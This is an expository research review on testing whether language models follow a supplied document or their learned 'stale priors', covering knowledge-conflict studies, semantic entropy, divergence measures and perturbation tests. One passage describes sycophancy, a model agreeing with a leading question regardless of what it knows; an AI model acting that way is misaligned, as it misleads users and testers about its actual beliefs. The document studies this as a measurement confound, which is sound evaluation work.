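A document that agrees with the model's memory is a weak test of reading, because the model can answer without using the document. It still reveals errors that conflict between the two doesn't cause, as does an edit that changes a document's wording but not its meaning. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". On questions their model had answered correctly before the edit, it still gave an answer matching neither name at least 15% of the time. Without this control, they might have attributed all such errors to conflict between memory and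 the document.

Unfamiliar subjects test reading more directly. If a document names the governor of an invented province, the model can't know the name from training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built such controls from 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They turned each introduction into a template and generated ten fictional versions, replacing people, places, dates and numbers in both the document and its 12 questions. The structure and the required reasoning stayed the same. They also searched Wikipedia and the web to confirm that the invented names did not belong to anything real.

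All nine models did worse on the fictional versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. On questions that only required finding a stated fact, it fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points, although the drop was not statistically significant for three models. Unfamiliar content is therefore somewhat harder even when memory and evidence don't conflict, and a tester should expect accuracy to be several points lower on invented subjects than on familiar ones.

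Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' failures on the fictional reasoning questions repeated the answer from the real article. This doesn't mean that stale priors are rare, because the fictional questions no longer named the real subject and so did little to prompt the model to recall it. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as the share grew further. They attribute the extra difficulty to conflict between the new details and the familiar names that remained.

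Suppose a model answers 92% of questions about invented subjects correctly but only 60% of conflict questions, and the documents in both sets have the same length and layout. If the model read both sets equally well, reading errors would account for about 8 of the 40 percentage points of error on the conflict questions. The other 32 points would need another explanation. A stale prior is one candidate, and a stronger one if most of those wrong answers repeat the learned answer.

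### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They measured reliance on memory with the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that models ignored the document about 47% of the time. But Longpre and colleagues' ratios vary widely. For their main model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared there. For the largest model they tested, it was at least 50% on familiar questions.

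Xie and colleagues found the opposite tendency two years later. When all the evidence contradicted its learned answer, ChatGPT kept that answer on only 3.7% of PopQA questions, excluding those where it chose "uncertain". This share, called the memorization ratio, was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM2.

One reason for the difference is the quality of the documents, since replacing a name often leaves clues to the original. Xie and colleagues give the example of a passage that makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer instead of editing existing text. They tested both kinds of evidence on the same models, which often kept their learned answers when names had been swapped but mostly followed the newly written passages. This is stronger evidence for the role of coherence than a comparison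 between the two studies, which used different models.

Training also mattered. Longpre and colleagues mainly tested a T5 model they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages. Some of these passages didn't contain the answer, which rewarded the model for memorizing. The more common such passages were in training, the more the model relied on memory. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

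Neither study's scoring is well suited to detecting noisy reading. The memorization ratio leaves out every response that is neither the learned answer nor the evidence answer. If 20% of responses give the learned answer, 20% give the evidence answer and 60% are scattered, the ratio is 50%, even though most responses suggest misreading. Xie and colleagues offered only the learned answer, the evidence answer and "uncertain", so their results could not show when a model had misread a name. Free-form answers avoid this problem, as do multiple-choice questions with several other wrong options.

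Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B favored the document's answer in 88% of cases with swapped names and 98% with coherent passages. The two kinds of passage were paired with different questions, so coherence may not explain the whole gap. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a one-sentence claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the document's answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

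Lengthening a passage changes more than its coherence. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted unrelated text about plant cells between a false claim and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that followed the claim rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage also made models rely on it more. Documents in the conflict and control conditions should therefore match in length, layout and the number of times they mention the answer.

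### The three-regimes study

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to contradict each other because they tested three different situations, or regimes. In the first, the model receives a document and a question, with no reminder of its learned answer. In the second, the model has to deal with both its learned answer and the document, for example because it has already committed to an answer. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

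The study used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question was paired with a plain statement giving a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The real director was Gus Trikonis.) Five models each answered every question without the statement, then again in a new conversation that included it. In a third condition, the conversation began with the question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by "New source disagrees", the false statement and the question again.

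The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The last two columns break down the results after commitment for the least and most viewed subjects.

| Model | Document alone | After committing to its own answer | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
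| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the document, every model except Llama followed it nearly every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. Once the models had committed to an answer, four of the five followed the document much less often, especially for famous subjects. Fame had a small effect on Gemini, and that effect depended on how the analysis treated answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory. Such answers made up 25.5% of DeepSeek's responses after commitment, so much of the time that DeepSeek didn't follow the document, it wasn't returning to memory either.

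How the tester created the commitment also mattered. In another condition, the tester quoted the model's earlier answer back to it in a single message ("You said ..."). GPT-5.5 then followed the document 98.2% of the time, almost as often as with the document alone. Commitment may not explain the whole drop in the longer conversation, because the model also saw the words "New source disagrees", which signaled a conflict. In either case, a tester should elicit the learned answer in a separate conversation, because asking for it just before showing the evidence can make the model hold to that answer, which is the behavior the test is meant to detect.

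Fame is only a rough guide to how strongly a model holds a belief. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "learned answers" were probably close to guesses. After the single-message reminder, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right. Fouilhé and colleagues measured fame by how often a country's name appears in text, and found a clear effect in 17 of 31 models and almost none in Qwen3-32B. The share of samples that give the learned answer without evidence measures the strength of a belief more directly.

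The study is limited in two other ways as a guide to stale priors. It recorded one answer per condition at a temperature of zero, so it doesn't show how much a model's answers vary across samples. Its questions also mostly concern facts that don't change, such as who directed a film. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance, but noted that this may differ for facts that do change, as earlier work with the DynamicQA question set suggests. A report of a new governor is more believable than a report of a new director for an old film, so models might accept it even more readily, but the study did not test this.

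### What the instructions ask for

Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the instruction the model was given. In a further experiment on 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models gave the document's answer almost every time. Under the second, GPT-5.5 gave it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6% and Gemini in 11.8%, but Llama gave it in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%.

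Giving the learned answer is clearly a failure if the model was told to use only the document, but correct if it was told to use its own knowledge, in which case following the document is the failure. With no instruction, the tester has to decide in advance which source the model should follow. "Use only the document" is the clearest instruction for testing stale priors, but it may suppress priors that would affect answers in ordinary use. Running the test with and without the instruction would show how much it suppresses them.

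Instructions don't always work this well. Sun and colleagues gave models longer passages and asked them to explain their answer before choosing from four options. Even when told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that supported its belief. When told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a supporting passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. More forceful wording doesn't reliably help. Telling models that they "MUST strictly and exclusively" use a source slightly raised Mistral-7B's average score but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5% to 30.8%. Conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy the relevant sentence from the passage.

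The unrelated document in the table of controls shows what a model does when it can't find an answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known subjects. The model answered 83.7% correctly without any documents. Given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It was following instructions, so these refusals are not failures to recall the facts or read the passages. Older models varied more. With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time in Xie and colleagues' study, while Llama2-7B gave an answer unrelated to the question 92% of the time.

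This control also helps to interpret stale responses, which can come from a strong belief or from unreadable evidence. If a model consistently abstains when a document contains no answer, it would probably also abstain on a conflict question when it couldn't find the answer, so a stale response from it is better evidence of a stale prior. If the model answers from memory whenever a document is unhelpful, a stale response could still have either cause. The control is imperfect because a model may respond differently to a blurred or confusing document than to one that is plainly about something else.

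### Design errors that imitate a stale prior

Incoherent swaps, such as the passage about London and the Washington Monument, are one such error. A tester would count the answer "Washington" as a stale response, although it may have come partly from the rest of the passage. Tighidet and colleagues avoided the problem with explicit rules for replacements. When a place changed, the word for its inhabitants had to change too. Parts had to add up to their totals, events had to stay in order, and numbers had to be realistic, which ruled out a person living to 800. This took about two hours per document, and people had to correct nearly half of the AI-drafted questions and answers.

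Real documents can contain similar clues, since a report that a new governor has taken office will often name the old one. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were more likely to keep a learned answer if it appeared anywhere in the document. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4's memorization ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4% when one passage supported its learned answer and another contradicted it. A tester can write two versions of each report, with and without the former officeholder's name, and compare the model's answers.

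A model may keep its own answer because the document's answer is implausible, even when the document is coherent. In the three-regimes study, one false statement named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who died in 1954. Such absurd statements explain a minority of the 60 cases in which Llama kept its own answer when given the document alone. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or place, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data.

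Recent models also resist obvious falsehoods, which is different from relying on a stale prior. In Luo and colleagues' study, models usually chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common sense or widely accepted facts. As documents became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter.

A failed edit can produce the same false impression. Fasolino used automatic rules to change names, change numbers or insert a "not", and logged whether each change was made. In 418 of 1,323 cases, there was nothing the rules could change, so the model received the original passages. When numbers had to be changed in three passages, the rule changed all three only 6% of the time. Without the log, a tester would expect a new answer, see the original one and conclude that the model had ignored the evidence, even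 though it had read the passage correctly.

Finally, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can make a model appear to hold a belief it doesn't. Asked "Is Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania?", a sycophantic model may say yes regardless of what it has learned, and the tester then records Wolf as the learned answer. If the tester repeats the question after showing the model the document, a second yes looks like a belief that survived the evidence. Sun and colleagues warn that larger models and those trained to follow instructions are more prone to this. They require a model to also reject the competing answer, which excludes cases where it agrees with both, but they acknowledge that some sycophancy may remain. An open question, such as "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?", avoids suggesting an answer.

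## Measuring the spread of repeated answers from one model

The tester asks the model each conflict question many times, first without the document and then with it. The tester then needs a way to compare the two sets of answers to each question.

### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a tester shows a model a report that Josh Shapiro has become governor of Pennsylvania, asks who the governor is, and draws ten samples.

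| Wording | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom Wolf" | 3 | Wolf |
| "The governor is Tom Wolf" | 2 | Wolf |
| "Governor Wolf" | 1 | Wolf |
| "Josh Shapiro" | 2 | Shapiro |
| "It's Josh Shapiro" | 1 | Shapiro |
| "Josh Shapira" | 1 | Shapira |

Self-consistency extracts the final answer from each sample, leaving out any reasoning before it, and picks the most common one. Here that is Wolf, with a vote share of 60%. The vote share can serve as a measure of confidence, but it would be 60% whether the other four samples all named Shapiro or named four different people.

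Entropy takes account of every answer:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

As before, $q_k$ is the share of samples that give answer $k$. Entropy is zero when all ten samples agree and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) when all ten differ. For the six wordings in the table it is 1.70, but this treats "Tom Wolf" and "Governor Wolf" as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to avoid this problem. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. The example has three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

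$$H = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.90$$

Kuhn and colleagues weight each answer by the probability the model assigns to it. Counting answers, as here, is simpler and also works when the developer doesn't reveal those probabilities.

A smaller language model groups the answers by judging whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. It needs the question because "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but means the same as a full sentence when it answers a question about the capital of France. These judgments matched human labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Grouping errors could distort a diagnosis. If the grouping model treats "Shapira" as a misspelling of "Shapiro", it groups a misreading with the correct answers, so a tester should check the groups by hand. For numerical answers, variance is usually more useful than entropy,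 because entropy doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. The answers 41, 44 and 47 have the same entropy as 4, 44 and 4,000.

Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough, and that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were looking for a pattern across thousands of questions, and ten samples give little information about any one question. A model that departs from its usual answer 26% of the time will produce ten identical answers in one set out of 20. With 50 samples, the same is true of a model that departs from its usual answer 6% of the time. Small samples also tend to understate entropy because they miss rare answers, so the tester should draw the same number of samples with and without the evidence.

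### Comparing answers with and without the evidence

The level of entropy matters less for diagnosis than how it changes when the model receives the evidence. If $H_0$ is the entropy of answers to the question alone and $H_E$ is the entropy with the evidence, the change in spread is

$$\Delta H = H_E - H_0$$

Suppose that without the report the model names Wolf nine times and Tom Corbett, an earlier governor, once. Then $H_0$ is 0.33, and the report has raised the entropy by 0.57.

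The change in spread doesn't show whether the answers themselves changed. If a model moves from ten answers of "Wolf" to ten of "Shapiro", the spread is zero both times. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two distributions of answers, $P$ without the evidence and $Q$ with it:

$$J = H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}Q\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the two sets of answers pooled in equal parts, minus the average of their separate entropies. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they have no answer in common. The table shows six possible results for the model that, without the report, named Wolf nine times and Corbett once.

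| Ten answers with the report | Entropy | Change in spread | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf 9, Corbett 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf 10 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| Wolf 6, Shapiro 3, Shapira 1 | 0.90 | +0.57 | 0.19 |
| Shapiro 9, Shapira 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shapira 9, Shapiro 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shapiro 3, seven new wrong names once each | 1.97 | +1.65 | 0.69 |

The spread may stay the same whether a model ignores the report or accepts it, but the divergence distinguishes the two cases. Neither spread nor divergence can distinguish a model that reads "Shapiro" correctly nine times from one that reads it as "Shapira" nine times, so the tester also has to look at the answers.

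The change in spread also doesn't measure how far the evidence moved the model, because a model that names Shapiro in 10% of samples and Wolf in the rest has the same entropy as one that names Shapiro in 90% and Wolf in the rest.

If a model answers without writing out any reasoning, all its samples come from a single pass over the input, so their spread can't show whether a second attempt would have gone differently.

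### DynamicQA: spread before the evidence

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used 5,689 questions of three kinds to test whether the spread of a model's answers without a document predicts whether the document will change its answer. One might expect it to, because a model that is unsure of a fact may accept a document's answer more readily.

The 2,500 questions about static facts and 2,495 about temporal facts came from PopQA. A fact counted as static if its Wikidata entry had no recorded edits, and as temporal if it had more than one. The other 694 questions, about disputable facts, came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes. Each question came with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, each giving a different answer, for a total of 11,378 test cases. For static and temporal facts, one version was the original and the other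 contained a similar but wrong name.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, three small models from 2023 and 2024. They drew ten answers to each question with and without the passage, grouped them by meaning and computed semantic entropy. They also introduced a coherent persuasion score, which measures how far the passage moved the model's output:

$$CP = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}(p_r, p_u)$$

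$R$ is the number of groups of answers without the passage, and $U$ is the number with it. Each $p$ is the average of the model's token probabilities over the answers in one group, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score compares every group without the passage to every group with it and averages the results. It is a rough measure, because a group containing one answer counts as much as a group containing nine. It can also be above zero when the passage has no effect, because if a model gives the same two groups of answers both times, half of the comparisons are between different answers.

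For Llama-2 on temporal facts, entropy without the passage had almost no correlation with the persuasion score ($r = 0.003$), and the subject's popularity had a weak one ($r = 0.10$). The number of edits had the strongest correlation ($r = -0.27$), but it accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Passages tended to influence the model less on facts with more edits. In the other two models, the correlation between entropy and persuasion was sometimes stronger, but its sign differed between models.

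The table gives the main results for static and temporal facts. "Persuaded" means the model switched to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" means it repeated an earlier answer that the passage contradicted.

| Measure | Facts | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Persuaded | Temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Stubborn | Static | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
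| Stubborn | Temporal | 9.4% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Entropy without and with the passage | Static | 17.7, 15.6 | 11.5, 11.8 | 10.4, 10.6 |
| Entropy without and with the passage | Temporal | 17.4, 15.4 | 11.7, 10.8 | 11.1, 10.5 |

These entropies are far above 2.30, the maximum for ten counted answers, because the study used a different formula. The formula averages the negative logarithm of each group's probability, weighting all groups equally, and the probability of any exact wording can be tiny. The scores therefore depend partly on how the model words its answers, so they can't be compared with entropies based on vote shares.

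The result is a good reason not to use the spread of a model's answers before it sees the evidence to predict whether the evidence will change its answer. But it doesn't rule out using the change in spread, which the correlation did not include. The table shows average changes, but these combine persuaded, stubborn and all other cases.

A regression in the same study comes closer to testing the change in entropy. It predicted whether a model would be persuaded or stubborn from entropy with and without the passage, along with popularity and edits. When entropy without the passage was held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy with the passage was associated with a chance of persuasion about 4 percentage points lower for Llama-2, but 2 points higher for Mistral and 8 points higher for Qwen2. A one-standard-deviation increase in edits was associated with a chance 5 to 8 points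 lower in all three models. A rise in spread may therefore mean different things in different models, although the regression did not separate misreading from stale priors.

DynamicQA is weak evidence about stale priors in particular. Without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so many of those answers were probably guesses. In most failures, the model also seemed to change its answer instead of repeating its earlier one. On temporal facts, Llama-2 failed to give the passage's answer in 34% of cases. It repeated its earlier answer in 9% and gave an answer that matched neither in about 25%, although some of the latter may be the old answer in different words.

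It is also unclear what the number of edits measures. Jeripity Venkata found no link between edits and resistance but also used questions from PopQA, so the conflicting results probably don't come from a difference in the kind of fact. A likelier reason is that Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the specific fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry. People also edit Wikidata to correct or add to facts that have not changed, so a "temporal" fact in DynamicQA may be one that can't go out of date.

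Augenstein, who co-wrote DynamicQA, later reported that tests with artificial documents exaggerate how often models reject what they are given. In a follow-up study of fact-checking with real retrieved documents, models rejected them less often.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Many methods for detecting errors assume that an answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where this assumption fails. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at 0.5. They called the first answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did.

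They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the total. If this pattern holds for current models, a low spread is an even weaker sign of a correct answer than it was for smaller ones.

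The definition depends on the temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. All 15 samples will agree on the wrong answer 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, and all 15 samples agree on it 83% of the time. A tester looking for the answer the evidence supports should therefore avoid low temperatures, which can hide it.

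Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one. A detector that guesses would score 0.5. The table shows the range of scores across the models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | What it uses | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
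|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The spread of sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Answer probability | The probabilities of the words in the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Trained probe | A small classifier applied to the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Among detectors that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at finding errors that varied between samples, but it was no better than guessing for self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having no spread. Some correct answers do have spread, so entropy can even rank these errors as more trustworthy than those answers. Spread measures the part of a model's error that varies between samples and misses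 the constant part, or bias. The probe did better because it doesn't rely on the answers alone, and adding a second model to it helped further.

None of the questions included evidence, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors would persist if the model were given a correct document. But it describes the starting point of a test for stale priors well. If the tester keeps only questions on which the model firmly holds an outdated belief, nearly all its answers before it sees the evidence will be self-consistent errors. Their low spread confirms that the belief is firm, but doesn't predict how the model will respond to the document.

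### What retrieved text does to the spread

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how such passages change the spread of answers. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and compared several measures of uncertainty.

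Almost any passage made the answers more uniform. On PopQA, Llama-2's average semantic entropy was 4.86 without a passage, 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with a relevant one. (The formula resembles DynamicQA's, so these scores can also exceed 2.30.) For Mistral, another measure, which approximates the number of distinct answers, fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with an irrelevant one, as low as with a relevant one. An exception was TriviaQA, where an irrelevant passage slightly raised Llama-2's entropy. The instructions may explain part of the fall, because they limited the answer to ten tokens only when there was a passage.

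Soudani and colleagues proposed five axioms that a good measure of uncertainty should follow when the passages given to the model are accurate. One covers a model that ignores evidence. If the model repeats its answer even though the passage contradicts it, the measured uncertainty should rise. The table shows how much Llama-2's average semantic entropy changed when the researchers supplied a relevant passage.

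| Effect on the answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | −0.98 | −0.35 | −1.57 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | −0.73 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Wrong answer became right | −1.96 | −1.69 | −1.83 |
| Right answer became wrong | −0.42 | +0.04 | −1.14 |

When the model repeated a wrong answer, its entropy fell on average, although the fall on PopQA was not statistically significant. The changes in entropy when a right answer became wrong were also not significant on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With passages from a common search program, entropy rose in only 32 to 36% of cases where Llama-2 repeated a wrong answer. This may be because a passage can rule out some alternatives without changing the model's top answer. For example, a report on the new governor might stop a model from naming Corbett while it still names Wolf, as in the second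 row of the table of governors.

The scoring may exaggerate this result. An answer counted as wrong unless it matched the official answer word for word, so some "repeated wrong answers" were probably right answers in different words, for which entropy should fall. A second analysis avoided this problem by using a classifier to judge whether the passage contradicted the answer, and it gave similar results. Neither analysis separated passages the model misread from passages it overrode, which is a more important limit for diagnosis. The study shows that entropy often doesn't rise as expected when a model ignores a passage, but it doesn't show that a stale prior lowers the spread.

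Uncertainty measures improved when the researchers combined them with a check on how well the passage supports the answer. On the three sets of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.72. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) trained a small model to predict how useful a passage would be to a particular language model, based on whether that model's answers were correct and whether the passage supported them. The small model matched or outperformed methods based on repeated sampling, and needed fewer answers from the language model. In both studies, the relationship between the passage and the answer provided information that the spread alone did not.

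A misleading passage can make a model more certain of its answer than a passage that supports the correct answer. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten retrieved passages per question, one at a time, and kept the answer whose tokens had the lowest entropy. This rule did better overall than using the passage the search program ranked first. But on average, 30.3% of the answers it kept came from misleading passages, slightly more than if it had picked passages at random (28.9%). In one example, the entropy was 0.0013 with a misleading passage and 0.0021 with one that supported the correct answer.

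The average effect was small. The entropy of the first answer token was 1.22 with misleading passages and 1.33 with all others, both helpful and irrelevant. Hsu and colleagues also trained a short text to insert between the passage and the question. In the same example, this text raised the entropy of the answer from the misleading passage about ninefold, and across all the questions it cut the use of misleading passages to 26.0%. Prompt wording can therefore change the spread considerably while the evidence stays the same, so a tester should keep the wording fixed.

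Similarly, a large divergence between answers with and without a passage shows that the passage had an effect, but not whether the effect was good. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) gives the example of two passages about the 2021 Super Bowl, one correctly placing it in Tampa and the other wrongly placing it in Glendale. Both can shift the model's answers a long way.

*Don't Pick a Winner* argues formally that Jensen–Shannon divergence can't show whether the passage or the model's memory is right. The measure is symmetric, so its value is the same if the two distributions are swapped. The researchers also gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with right and wrong context, and measured the divergence at the first word of the answer. It was higher with the wrong context for 68% of questions, by 0.069 on average. But it didn't show whether the model's memory was worth trusting. Among the wrong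 contexts, it was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This matters because some systems, such as AdaCAD, use the divergence to decide how strongly to favor the context. When given wrong contexts for questions it could answer correctly from memory, a model using AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the same model without it. A tester who has confirmed that the document is true doesn't face this problem.

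A damaged image doesn't always increase the spread of answers. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives that losing the important parts of an image raises the entropy of the answers when the remaining parts suggest conflicting answers. If the model's prior dominates instead, the model may become confidently wrong, and entropy may not rise.

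### Which readings are safe

A high spread when the model is given the evidence means that it has not settled on an answer. If its answers were equally varied without the evidence, it probably had no firm learned answer, so a stale prior is a poor explanation. If its answers were uniform without the evidence and are widely scattered with it, noisy reading is a better explanation than a stale prior.

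From a low spread, the tester can safely conclude only that the answer is stable for this input at this temperature. On a conflict question, the model succeeds if every sample gives the evidence answer. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, and it matches neither the evidence nor the learned answer, this suggests a shared misreading. If every sample gives the learned answer, both causes remain possible.

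A rise in spread is most useful when the answer in the evidence starts to appear. Suppose the model never names Shapiro in 50 samples without the report, but with it names him in 15 of 50 and Wolf in the other 35. The report's content has clearly reached the output, so the report was at least partly readable. This makes a stale prior more likely but not certain, because a partly legible report and a moderately strong belief could produce the same split. We learn little if spread doesn't rise, since entropy rose in only about a third of the cases in which Llama-2 repeated a wrong answer.

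A fall in spread is the least helpful result for identifying the cause, because relevant, irrelevant and misleading passages can all produce one, and so can an instruction to answer briefly. The tester can remove some of these effects by using the unrelated control document as the baseline, instead of the question alone. In Soudani and colleagues' results, for example, semantic entropy rose by 0.22 to 0.42 across the three sets of questions when an irrelevant passage left Llama-2's answer unchanged. The added text alone is therefore unlikely to explain why entropy fell when the model repeated a wrong answer despite a relevant passage.

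## Changing the evidence and sorting the wrong answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, drawing more samples won't reveal whether it misread the evidence, so the tester has to change the input. The tester can change the appearance of the evidence but not its content, which gives the model another chance to read it, or change the content to see whether the answers change too.

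### Why resampling may not repeat the reading

Repeated samples all use the same encoded image. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, studied how this affects the spread of answers. They used VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests one answer while the picture shows another, and kept the pictures that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong. For each picture, they translated the model's internal image tokens into probabilities over words. When these probabilities had high entropy, meaning the model's representation of the picture was vague, its answers varied. When entropy was low, meaning the representation was definite, the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

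The researchers then added light random noise to the picture before each sample. Where the representation was definite without noise, semantic entropy rose by an average of 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The noise also made entropy better at flagging wrong answers. On AOKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the picture, its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL and by about 0.04 for two other models. With the researchers' own measure of spread, noise confined to the objects mentioned in the question or answer worked better (0.79) than noise elsewhere (0.75). The extra spread therefore seems to reflect how the model processes the relevant parts of the picture.

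But it doesn't identify the cause of an error. VILP deliberately sets the model's expectations against the evidence, so the noise may sometimes change whether the model follows its prior or its correct reading of the evidence, rather than reveal a misreading.

Rewording the question mainly tests how sensitive a model is to wording, rather than whether it misread the evidence. Ta and colleagues combined several paraphrases of each VILP question with several noisy copies of its picture, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, 54% of the answers in an average group came from a single paraphrase, but only 39% came from a single copy of the picture. Three other models also gave answers that depended more on the wording than on the noise. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrases also moved a numerical representation of the input about four times as far as the noise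 did. Still, a tester who suspects a misreading should alter the evidence and leave the question alone. The tester can shift an image slightly or redraw it in another style, and can reformat a document or reorder its sentences.

Small changes to the evidence often change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash frequently failed after shifts of a few pixels. Models were far more likely to be right when their answers stayed the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), moving or padding the image changed the answer of the small model Qwen3-VL-2B for 16 to 17% of images, and laying text over the image changed it for 24%. In one test in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), models had to locate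 a lesion on medical scans. Reversing the order of one type of scan changed GPT-5.4's answer in 28% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 14%. Rewording the question changed about 12% of each model's answers.

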